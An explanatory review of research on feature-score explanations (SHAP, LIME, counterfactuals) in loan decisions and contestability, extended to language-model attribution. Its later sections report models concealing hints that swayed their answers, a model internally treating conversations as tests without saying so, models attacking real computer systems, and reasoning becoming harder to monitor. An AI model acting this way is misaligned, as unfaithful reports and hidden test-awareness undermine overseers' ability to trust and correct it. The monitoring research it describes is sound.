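The small gain from explanations may come from people following the model more often. If the model is more accurate than the loan officer, following it more often will tend to raise her accuracy, even if she has not become better at telling good advice from bad.

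### Why scores can't help a perfect reasoner

Guo and colleagues make a theoretical argument that limits how explanations can help. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome goes with each combination of features and always picks the action with the best expected result. The value of any information to this person is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

Here V is the information, a is an action, s is the true state of the world, and u is the payoff. The formula averages the payoffs from choosing the best action for each thing the person might learn.

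Suppose 30% of applicants with Ben's features would repay a loan. A repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and an unpaid one costs it $2,000. Lending to Ben has an expected payoff of 0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × $2,000, or −$1,100, so an ideal loan officer turns him down. She then sees his SHAP scores, in which his income counts heavily against him. Every applicant with Ben's features has the same scores, so his chance of repaying is still 30% and seeing the scores can't improve her decision.

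The general result is

R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The result holds for any explanation computed from the features and the prediction. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing alone can't make information more useful.

By the same reasoning, the prediction is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has all the model's inputs. Real people clearly benefit from predictions, so the theorem is consistent with explanations being useful too. It implies that any benefit must come from people not making full use of the information they already have.

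Guo and colleagues describe two such failures. Some people perceive the features only imprecisely, and they may find it easier to work out how the explanation relates to the outcome than how the features do. For example, a loan officer with thirty entries to read might overlook a bad payment record until she sees its large score. Others have sound beliefs but don't always choose the best action. They might judge whether the prediction is right by checking whether the features with high scores are the ones they would have considered important.

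Both routes require some knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know how income or payment records relate to repayment can't judge the advice or the scores. That person would learn more from being told how often the model is right.

### Two experiments with text

Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two earlier studies. In one, people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The table shows how much accuracy changed when people saw an explanation.

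| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Opinions of books | Highlights for the likelier answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Opinions of beer | Highlights for the likelier answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |

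The other explanations in the second study, including some written by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

The reanalysis offers a reason for the difference. When people tried to spot fake reviews without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the improvement that an ideal reasoner could get from the text, which left plenty of room for help. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected.

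Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the second result before anyone ran the study. That would be valuable to a bank, which could first test its loan officers without explanations to find out whether scores could improve their decisions. But the researchers already knew both results, so predicting the outcomes of new experiments would be a better test.

The result for random highlights weakens the case for feature scores more than any other. These highlights marked words unrelated to how the classifier worked, yet they produced about 70% of the improvement from the real highlights. The two intervals overlap, so the real difference could be smaller or larger. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or take the system more seriously. In either case, the information in the scores would not explain the whole ten-point improvement.

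### Can people check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation must make the AI's answer easy to check if it is to help people do better than they or the AI would alone. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way through, and a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it and reject it if it runs into a wall.

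A feature score rarely allows this kind of check. The loan officer can see from a large negative score that income influenced the recommendation, but not whether Ben would repay. A score that fits her own view may just make her more confident, and she may find it easier to explain away one that doesn't than to change her mind. She can use the score to decide which entry to compare with Ben's documents, which would catch an error in the data but not in the model.

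Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them, including mazes and trivia questions, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other 24, people working with the AI did better than either alone in only three, and in those three, the AI's advice with a confidence score had the same effect without an explanation.

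Eighteen of the 29 tasks used feature scores or highlighted words. They included financial lending, fraud detection, and an experiment on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. There is no clear evidence in any of the 18 that the scores or highlights helped people and AI together outperform either people or AI alone.

Doing better than both is a demanding standard, though. In the fake-review study, Guo and colleagues found that highlights raised people's accuracy by ten points, but people were still less accurate than the AI. A gain like this would still be an improvement for a bank whose loan officers make the final decision anyway.

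Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that an explanation must let people check the answer. They point out that information can help people make better use of what they know without revealing the answer. A warning that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants doesn't show whether an applicant will repay, but it could prompt the loan officer to rely more on her interview notes. The argument is sound, but Fok and Weld's table suggests that feature scores seldom have this effect in practice.

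### Following the AI more often

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations on loan decisions with 306 participants recruited online, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each participant judged ten applicants from eleven features, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time.

One group saw only the advice. A second could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different inputs. Other groups got the same explanations through a chat interface, which ran on a large language model for one of them.

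| Average result | Advice alone | Dashboard | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people's behaviour changed much more. People with the dashboard agreed with the AI more often. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only about half as often as people without explanations. They also seem to have corrected more of their own mistakes, though for the dashboard that difference was not significant. The good and bad changes of mind largely cancelled out in overall accuracy.

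All the groups also did worse than the AI. Anyone who had accepted its advice every time would have judged 70% of the applicants correctly, so a rise in accuracy after an explanation doesn't by itself show that people have become better judges.

He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have seen an explanation believe they understand the system better than they do. Participants with the dashboard did rate the AI as more understandable and predictable. The language model's fluent answers may have made this worse. People who used it were the least able to name the features SHAP ranked as most important to the AI, and the least likely to stand by a correct answer. The experiment can't show that an illusion caused the behaviour, and because the dashboard combined five methods, it can't isolate the effect of SHAP scores.

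Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) isolated feature explanations more cleanly in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and only some saw which features each piece of advice was based on. The researchers measured "negative consultations", which appear to be cases where taking the advice made a decision worse.

The explanations directly reduced negative consultations, but they also indirectly increased them by leading people to see the AI as more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on cases where the advice helped. They randomly assigned the explanations but not trust or the sense of responsibility, so their account of why people relied on the AI too much is less certain than the effect of the explanations.

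Loan officers may also react differently from one another. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments on loans and job applications, with 242 participants in total. Some participants saw feature scores for the case they were judging, and others saw rules or a summary of how the model works. All the advice came with an explanation, so the analysis can only compare kinds of explanation.

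When the AI was right, people with feature scores had about 1.5 times the odds of deciding correctly that the other group had. High stated confidence from the AI had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 2.8. But when the AI is right, deciding correctly just means agreeing with it, so a method that makes people more compliant would also raise these odds.

When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect of feature scores depended on how much people enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People low on this trait copied the AI's mistake less often when they saw feature scores, while people high on it copied the mistake more often. The finding rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant, so it doesn't justify testing bank staff for this trait.

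### Deciding when to let the AI decide

The clearest positive results come from experiments in which people chose whether to use an AI's advice before seeing it. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two such experiments with professionals, who could make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI.

In the first study, 149 German real estate agents estimated the listing prices of four apartments. All saw three example apartments with the AI's price predictions. A randomly chosen group also saw SHAP plots of how each feature, such as living space, affected the AI's predictions in general. They never saw scores for the apartments they had to price.

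| Average result | No explanation | SHAP plots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own estimates agents expected to be accurate | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share that was accurate (within 10% of the listing price) | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Error, counting the AI's prediction where agents handed over | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents were very overconfident, and the plots made them somewhat less so. They handed more apartments to the AI, and their average error fell by 45%. Their own accuracy didn't improve significantly, but they mostly seem to have become better at recognizing which apartments they were likely to get wrong.

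The researchers checked whether the plots had taught the agents how to price apartments. For one of the four apartments, agents had to decide whether to hand it over before they saw any details. If they had learned to estimate prices from the plots, they should also have done better on these apartments when they kept them. They didn't, so the plots probably helped them choose which apartments to keep.

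The second experiment is closer to the bank's situation. Its participants worked in finance and insurance and predicted whether borrowers on an online lending platform had repaid their loans. The researchers removed inattentive participants, leaving 152 people who each judged 30 loans. With the SHAP plots, the gap between expected and actual accuracy fell from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points. People handed over 59.1% of the loans instead of 53.5%, and the share of correct outcomes rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

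The improvement came from loans that people generally find hard to judge, and there was no significant effect on the rest. Confidence also fell for the loans that people judge well. Participants in an earlier test had got about 80% of those right, but people without explanations were only 70% confident about them, and people with the plots were 66% confident. A loan officer who loses confidence in this way might start handing over cases that she is good at.

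The plots reduced confidence mainly among people who said the AI's reasoning differed from their own, and hardly changed it among those who found the reasoning similar. A loan officer, for example, has a reason to doubt herself when she learns that the model relies heavily on something she ignores. But the researchers didn't assign people to agree or disagree with the AI, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed to the result.

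These results are consistent with the meta-analyses because the task was different. In most experiments, people see the AI's answer and must decide whether it is right, which a feature score rarely reveals. Here they only had to judge whether they were likely to do badly themselves, and an overview of the model's reasoning gave them some evidence about that. A bank that wanted the same benefit would show its loan officers the general plots during training instead of adding scores to every application.

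Telling loan officers how often they and the model have each been right might provide the same benefit more easily. The experiments can't show whether the plots work better than this, because the researchers deliberately gave people no feedback and withheld the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, the AI alone would have had an average error of €113,524, well below the agents' average error with its help.

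Better understanding of the AI does not explain the agents' better decisions either. The researchers asked them to guess what price the AI would predict for each apartment, and those who had seen the plots did no better than those who hadn't.

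## Can a feature score help someone challenge a decision?

Ben can accept the bank's rejection and look for recourse, which means changes he can make to get a better decision next time, such as finding a steady job. He can instead argue that the bank was wrong. Contestability is his ability to show this and have the decision reversed.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that seeking recourse and contesting a decision put a rejected loan applicant in different positions. If he wants recourse, he assumes the decision was sound and looks to the bank for advice. If he contests the decision, he suspects an error that the bank may not want him to find. Advice to get a job is useless to him if the bank recorded by mistake that he has no stable income.

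### The counterfactual proposal

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant that his income was £30,000 and that he would have got the loan with £45,000. The lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

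Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change. The income example shows the applicant what to change, but it helps him contest the decision mainly if the £30,000 figure is wrong. If the figure is right, he has little basis for a challenge, because he hasn't learned why the lender wants £45,000. Wachter and colleagues also acknowledge that explaining the first decision has no practical effect if a person then decides the case afresh and ignores the model.

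They were more doubtful about methods like LIME, which can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even in simple cases. They knew of no work on how to explain these limits to laypeople.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that recourse takes the decision as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the model's designers to the person affected. They also note that Wachter and colleagues give only one example of a counterfactual leading to a challenge, and that it involves inaccurate or missing data.

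### When an explanation looks wrong

Selbst and Barocas describe another way explanations can expose errors. A model trained to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma would suspect a mistake. The pattern was real in the hospital data, but only because people with asthma came in sooner and got faster treatment. The explanation shows what the model relies on, and people judge it using what they already know. Selbst and Barocas call intuition the unacknowledged bridge between the explanation and that judgment.

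This works when a pattern is obviously wrong. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, even a doctor might not have known whether to believe it. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected, and intuition is a poor way to judge those patterns.

People also accept plausible explanations too easily. While writing about the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they checked, and they would have found the explanation convincing either way.

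### A larger loan with a better chance of approval

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what it proves when a score clashes with intuition. They trained a decision tree on data about 1,000 German borrowers and picked a rejected applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight of 0.0614, which suggests that asking for more would have improved the applicant's chances. The model did approve the same application when the amount was raised to 1,382.

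Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions to work out whether the applicant could use this to overturn the rejection. The lender in the table approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying.

| Decision | What it depends on | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether the applicant will in fact repay | She will repay | Approve |
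| Epistemically correct | The real chance of repayment for people with her true features | 55% | Approve |
| Actual | The model's estimate from the entries on file | 40% | Reject |

"Normatively" here refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay. The lender can't know in advance whether the applicant will repay, so it sets a cut-off that accepts some risk of error. The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model is inaccurate or an entry is wrong.

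Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations from LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors (which finds a rule that almost always determines the model's decision in similar cases) show only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like the applicant's, even when the person's intuition is correct.

A counterfactual might show that a model rejects an application for 1,344 but would approve a nearly identical one for 1,382. If both should get the same decision, one decision must be wrong, but it could be the approval. In one of the researchers' counterexamples, the model's estimate for weak applicants is twice their real chance of repaying. Someone with a real chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is rejected, while someone with 26% gets 52% and is approved, although the lender should have rejected both.

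LIME's weight proves even less. Suppose that borrowing slightly more lowers the applicant's real chance of repaying from 30% to 29%, while the model's estimate rises from 30% to 31%. The model has the direction wrong, but with a cut-off of 50% it is right to reject the applicant for either loan. The weight can prove that the direction is wrong only if LIME's simple model fits well and uses only nearby cases. LIME's usual weighting still counts distant cases slightly, so the feature's odd weight could partly reflect applicants who are further away.

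The German example shows that such clashes can happen, not that they are common. The researchers let the tree grow without limit so that it would overfit, and it was right about 68% of applicants, whereas approving everyone would have been right about 70%. They also chose the rejected applicant who needed the smallest change.

The result for Anchors needs a qualification. If everyone with large savings should get a loan, and the model rejects an applicant with large savings, then her own rejection is wrong, not just some nearby decision. The counterexample avoids this because the intuitive rule doesn't cover its applicant. But the qualification does little to support the case for explanations, because the applicant with large savings could make the same argument from her savings and the rejection letter, without an Anchor.

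### Does the argument extend to SHAP?

Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods, but they don't prove a result for SHAP. They say in a footnote that a related method, counterfactual Shapley values, can't reliably detect even nearby errors because it depends heavily on the model's predictions for distant cases.

Ordinary SHAP has the same weakness. Suppose half of all applicants want small loans and half want large ones, and a model predicts repayment from the loan amount alone. It correctly estimates that 60% of small loans will be repaid, but it estimates 90% for large loans when the real figure is 30%. The average estimate is 75%, so someone who wants a small loan gets a SHAP score of −15 percentage points for the amount. This score looks absurd because small loans are safer, and it results from the model's error about large loans, even though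 its estimate for her is correct.

Ben's scores would be the same whether or not he would repay, so he needs a fact from outside the model to show that the bank misjudged him.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards.

Equally good models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. A lender could train 100 models in the same way, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and all of them could pass its accuracy test. Suppose 70 of them reject Ben and 30 approve him. If he should get the loan, 70 are wrong, and if he shouldn't, 30 are wrong. So one of these models picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him.

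This is a good reason to review Ben's case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The guaranteed chance of error can't exceed 50%, and it doesn't show which models are right. If 95 of the models approved Ben and the lender happened to use one of the other five, the guaranteed chance of error would fall to 5%, even though his complaint would seem stronger.

If Ben proves that the bank's data about him is wrong, and the model approves him once the bank corrects it, the bank has to reverse the decision or doubt its model. For example, if the bank missed his stable income, correcting the entry would get him the loan, though correcting the same mistake for Ana would not get her one. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of other inputs.

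An applicant may have evidence that could overrule a decision but that the model has no feature for, such as a signed contract for a job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence. They offer a proof that using more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are the best possible.

That proof works only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance. It approves them all and makes 30 bad loans. New evidence then shows that half have a 95% chance and half have 75%. The lender now approves only the better half, makes 5 bad loans and turns away 75 people who would have repaid, so it makes 80 mistakes instead of 30. But a cut-off of 80% makes sense when a bad loan costs four times as much as turning away a good borrower.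 If each good borrower turned away counts as 1 and each bad loan as 4, the lender's losses fall from 120 to 95. The argument for using new evidence still holds, but the benefit is a lower total cost, not necessarily fewer mistakes.

In practice, the lender has no model that can take a job contract into account, so the applicant has to argue that the contract matters. The approach also assumes that the lender wants to follow its own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues leave for future work the cases where the lender's and applicant's interests conflict.

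### Discrimination and other grounds for a challenge

An explanation can be more useful for raising ethical objections, which Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside. If someone learns that she would have got a job interview if she had been white, she has a strong complaint even if the model predicts accurately. Huang and Grote argue that this counterfactual alone may be enough to justify demanding that the employer revoke the decision.

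Most challenges need more than a feature score. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after employers used personality tests to screen applicants. His complaint depends on whether he would have got an interview with a better test result. He would also have to show that he scored badly because of his condition and that the condition doesn't affect his work.

The counterfactuals that help someone challenge a decision are rarely the ones a company would offer as advice, because advice covers things people can change and discrimination complaints usually concern traits they can't, such as race or age. Combinations of features also need checking. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Ten such yes-or-no features can be changed in 1,023 combinations, and a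 company could reveal only the harmless ones.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They limit the number because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Their proposal would cost more than an automatic explanation, but the person would no longer depend on the company to choose the right counterfactual.

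### A justification instead of an explanation

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the law needs lenders to justify their decisions, and that a technical explanation doesn't do this. A judge has to give reasons that others can examine, but nobody expects her to report which neurons fired while she was deciding a case. If she relies on an expert witness, she still has to give reasons and can't just write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a scoring system should have the same duty.

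A justification would set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and the reasoning that connects them. The bank might tell Ben that the loan requires monthly payments, that his file shows no regular income, and that it doesn't accept a guarantor as a substitute because collecting from guarantors is slow and often fails. Ben could dispute the claims about his income or guarantors. His three SHAP scores contain no reasoning for him to dispute. Górski calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper without giving consumers the arguments they need.

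This is a convincing account of what Ben needs, but a bank can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with its model. Górski acknowledges that judges may do something similar, but a model will keep applying its real pattern to the next applicant whatever the bank writes. If the model had actually rejected Ben because of his postcode, he could win the argument about guarantors without addressing the actual cause. The Court of Justice, which tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest, requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. A bank therefore still needs a correct technical account to check that its justification gives the real reason, even if Ben never sees that account. This check matters even more if language models write the justifications, a possibility that Górski is exploring.

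### Which entry should an applicant check?

The best argument for feature scores is that they can help people decide what to check. In Ben's case, income has by far the largest score. If he has had a steady job for years, that score gives him a reason to ask what the bank has on file.

A score can also suggest which new evidence to bring. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that his diet made the difference. The likely reason is that vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. He would need to know a fair amount about nutrition to make that argument.

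Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. A surprising score could reasonably start a review. The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues are about overturning decisions, so they don't rule this out.

However, the largest score doesn't always belong to the wrong entry. Suppose only 10% of the bank's applicants have a guarantor, and the other two features are still evenly split. A woman with a stable income and a bad payment record has a guarantor, but the bank has lost the form.

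| Entry on file | SHAP score | Is the entry correct? | Would changing it get her the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income: yes | +0.142 | yes | no |
| Clean record: no | −0.358 | yes | yes |
| Guarantor: no | −0.058 | no | yes |

The applicant's payment record scores six times as much as her missing guarantor, because most applicants have no guarantor either. She would probably check her payment record first, find that it is correct and perhaps give up. A list of every change that would be enough by itself to get her the loan would give the two entries equal prominence.

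Huang and Grote make a similar point about Aisha, an imaginary mortgage applicant whose lender has recorded her debts or income incorrectly. A counterfactual might mention the wrong entry, but the lender would find the error more reliably by showing her the whole record and asking whether it is correct. A lender with hundreds of entries per applicant could still show the whole record and use the scores to put the most influential entries first. The applicant could start with those and still find the missing guarantor further down.

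## Do feature scores work for large language models?

Suppose a loan officer pastes Ben's whole 98-sentence file into a chatbot and asks for a written assessment. Feature scores can still show which parts of the file influenced the assessment, but someone has to decide what counts as a feature, what it means to remove one, and which part of the assessment to explain.

### When the input and the output are both text

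The features can be words, sentences or whole documents. Ten documents form only 1,024 sets, but 98 sentences form about 3 × 10²⁹, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley scores for them by trying every set.

For the bank's three-feature model, leaving out a feature means replacing its value with values from other applicants. For a language model, there is no obvious set of sentences to draw replacements from, so most methods delete the text or replace it with a placeholder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this gives the model inputs unlike those it saw in training. Deleting single words often leaves broken sentences. Deleting whole sentences does less damage, but if "Ben lost his job in March" is deleted, "This ended his only income" no longer makes sense.

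The output is also harder to define, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by running a prompt 500 times and explaining the most frequent response. That wouldn't work for a page-long assessment, because the model might never produce the same text twice. Even if it gave each of 200 words a probability of 90%, the probability of that exact text would be less than one in a billion. It usually makes more sense to explain one sentence of the answer.

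### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the idea behind LIME to language models. Their method scores the sentences of a text supplied with a question:

1. Choose a statement in the model's answer.
2. Delete a random selection of the supplied sentences, giving each a 50% chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would still produce the statement.
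4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
5. Repeat this with other random selections, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fitting includes a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Without it, the method would need far more runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only two of the sentences had much influence on the answer.

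When the method scores a later sentence of the answer, it leaves the earlier sentences in place. If the chatbot first writes that Ben has no regular income and then recommends rejecting him, the recommendation may stay likely even after the method deletes his income from the file.

Repetition in the file also matters. Suppose two sentences say that Ben has no regular income. The chatbot has a 90% chance of repeating this if its input includes at least one of them, and a 10% chance if it includes neither.

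| Sentences left in the file | Actual log-odds | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| One | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Neither | −2.2 | −1.1 |

If all combinations are equally common and there is no penalty, each sentence gets a score of 2.2. A method that deleted one sentence at a time would give both sentences a score of zero, the same mistake that Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out with "1 OR 1". The linear model avoids this mistake, but it wrongly predicts that deleting just one of them would make a difference.

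### How accurate are the scores?

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three other methods on three openly available language models. AttriBoT approximates the effect of deleting one piece of text at a time, and TracLLM combines a similar measure with a search through long texts. TokenShapley scores words or parts of words by applying a Shapley-style formula to the model's internal representations.

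| Method | Predicting the effect of deletions | Same ranking after the model learned some of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 to 0.94 | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 to 0.82 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 to 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

The first column gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of deleting text, on three sets of questions and news articles. A perfect result in either column would be 1. ContextCite was the best method in every comparison, partly because it fits its scores to this kind of deletion. Still, a high correlation means that the scores are a good guide to the effect of deleting part of the text.

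For the second column, the researchers used 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with six passages of background. They trained the models on the source documents for three of the passages and compared the passage rankings from before and after training. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on this measure, so some of the rankings had changed almost completely.

Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. But if the model no longer needs the passage, deleting it has less effect, and the score should fall. The more serious problem is that a reader can't tell from a low score whether the passage is irrelevant or the model learned its contents in training. When the researchers tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had learned from, the best method was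 right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Repetition also affected these tests. For the largest model, the passage ContextCite ranked highest provided 57% of the accuracy gained from all six passages when used alone, but deleting it lost only 7% of that gain. The other passages evidently contained much of the same information.

Some tests compare word-scoring methods by keeping more of the words that each method scores highly. A method that gives high scores to most words therefore keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount of text.

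### Can the model just tell us its reasons?

A chatbot can also write out reasons for its answer, which are easier to read than scores for 98 sentences. But nothing in how a language model works guarantees that those reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* with 1,708 trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure" and told the model to end its answer by naming any supplied information it had relied on. They counted a hint as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the hint, but at most once in four tries without it. They counted a hint as not influential if the model didn't adopt the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times in four tries without the hint.

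| Model | Credited an influential hint | Credited a hint that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 68% | 10% |

Nine of the eleven leading models credited influential hints in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited them much more often, but it credited hints that had made no difference almost as often, so a reader can learn very little from its statements.

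The leading models adopted between 0.6% and 12% of wrong hints, depending on the model and type of question, so these percentages don't mean that hints usually changed the answers. How often models credited hints also varied with the kind of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of influential hints from users, but 92% of influential answer keys in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). A single figure for how honest a model's reasons are would therefore be misleading.

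The special training in the last row used the model's own answers. The researchers reran each question without the added hint, checked whether the answer changed, and corrected only the line that named what the model had relied on. This worked much better than training the model to mention the hint in the reasoning it writes before its answer. That training made the reasoning fairly informative, but the final answer did no better than chance at separating influential hints from others.

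The training barely helped with notes in the system prompt. If a bank privately instructed its chatbot to be wary of applicants with guarantors, Ben couldn't count on the chatbot to mention it, even after training like this.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to turn a piece of internal activity into a written description and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. A better reconstruction means the description contains more information about the activity.

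Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the conversation as a test, although its output hadn't mentioned this. An input score might show which part of the prompt mattered, but not that the model was treating the conversation as a test. The method's training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

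Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they call the work preliminary. All these tools need access to the model's internals. A bank that rents a chatbot from another company usually won't have that access, and Ben certainly won't.

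Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitoring that inspects internal activity directly. The team also needs to find out why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

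Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### An audit with five explanations

Guo and colleagues tested whether information about a language model's internal activity helps an auditor make a correct decision. They trained one model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test case, the auditor saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

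The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that each tend to respond to one kind of content. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a short description of each pattern. The five explanation types listed the one, two, three, four or five most important patterns.

| Patterns shown | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
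| 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 5 |

An ideal reasoner would have learned almost everything useful from three patterns. The auditor gained only two points from three patterns and four from five, so it left most of the available information unused.

Qwen3-14B both wrote the descriptions and made the auditing decisions, with no human auditors. A human expert might have done better or worse. The experiment also didn't include scores for words in the prompt, so it can't show whether internal patterns are more useful than input scores. A real auditor could look at many outputs from the same model before deciding, which would probably help more than a longer list of patterns for one output.

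### Where input scores are still useful

Input scores are most useful when the answer should come from a supplied text. Suppose the chatbot writes that Ben earns $3,000 a month, but the figure in his file is his guarantor's income. A search for sentences that support the claim would find nothing. ContextCite identifies sentences that caused the claim, so it could lead the loan officer to the one about the guarantor, where she could see the mistake. This is one of the few cases where a score helps someone check the answer itself, not just how the model used the evidence.

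Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a language model on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The model was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences than when it was given the whole text. Its answers also improved when it answered again using only those sentences.

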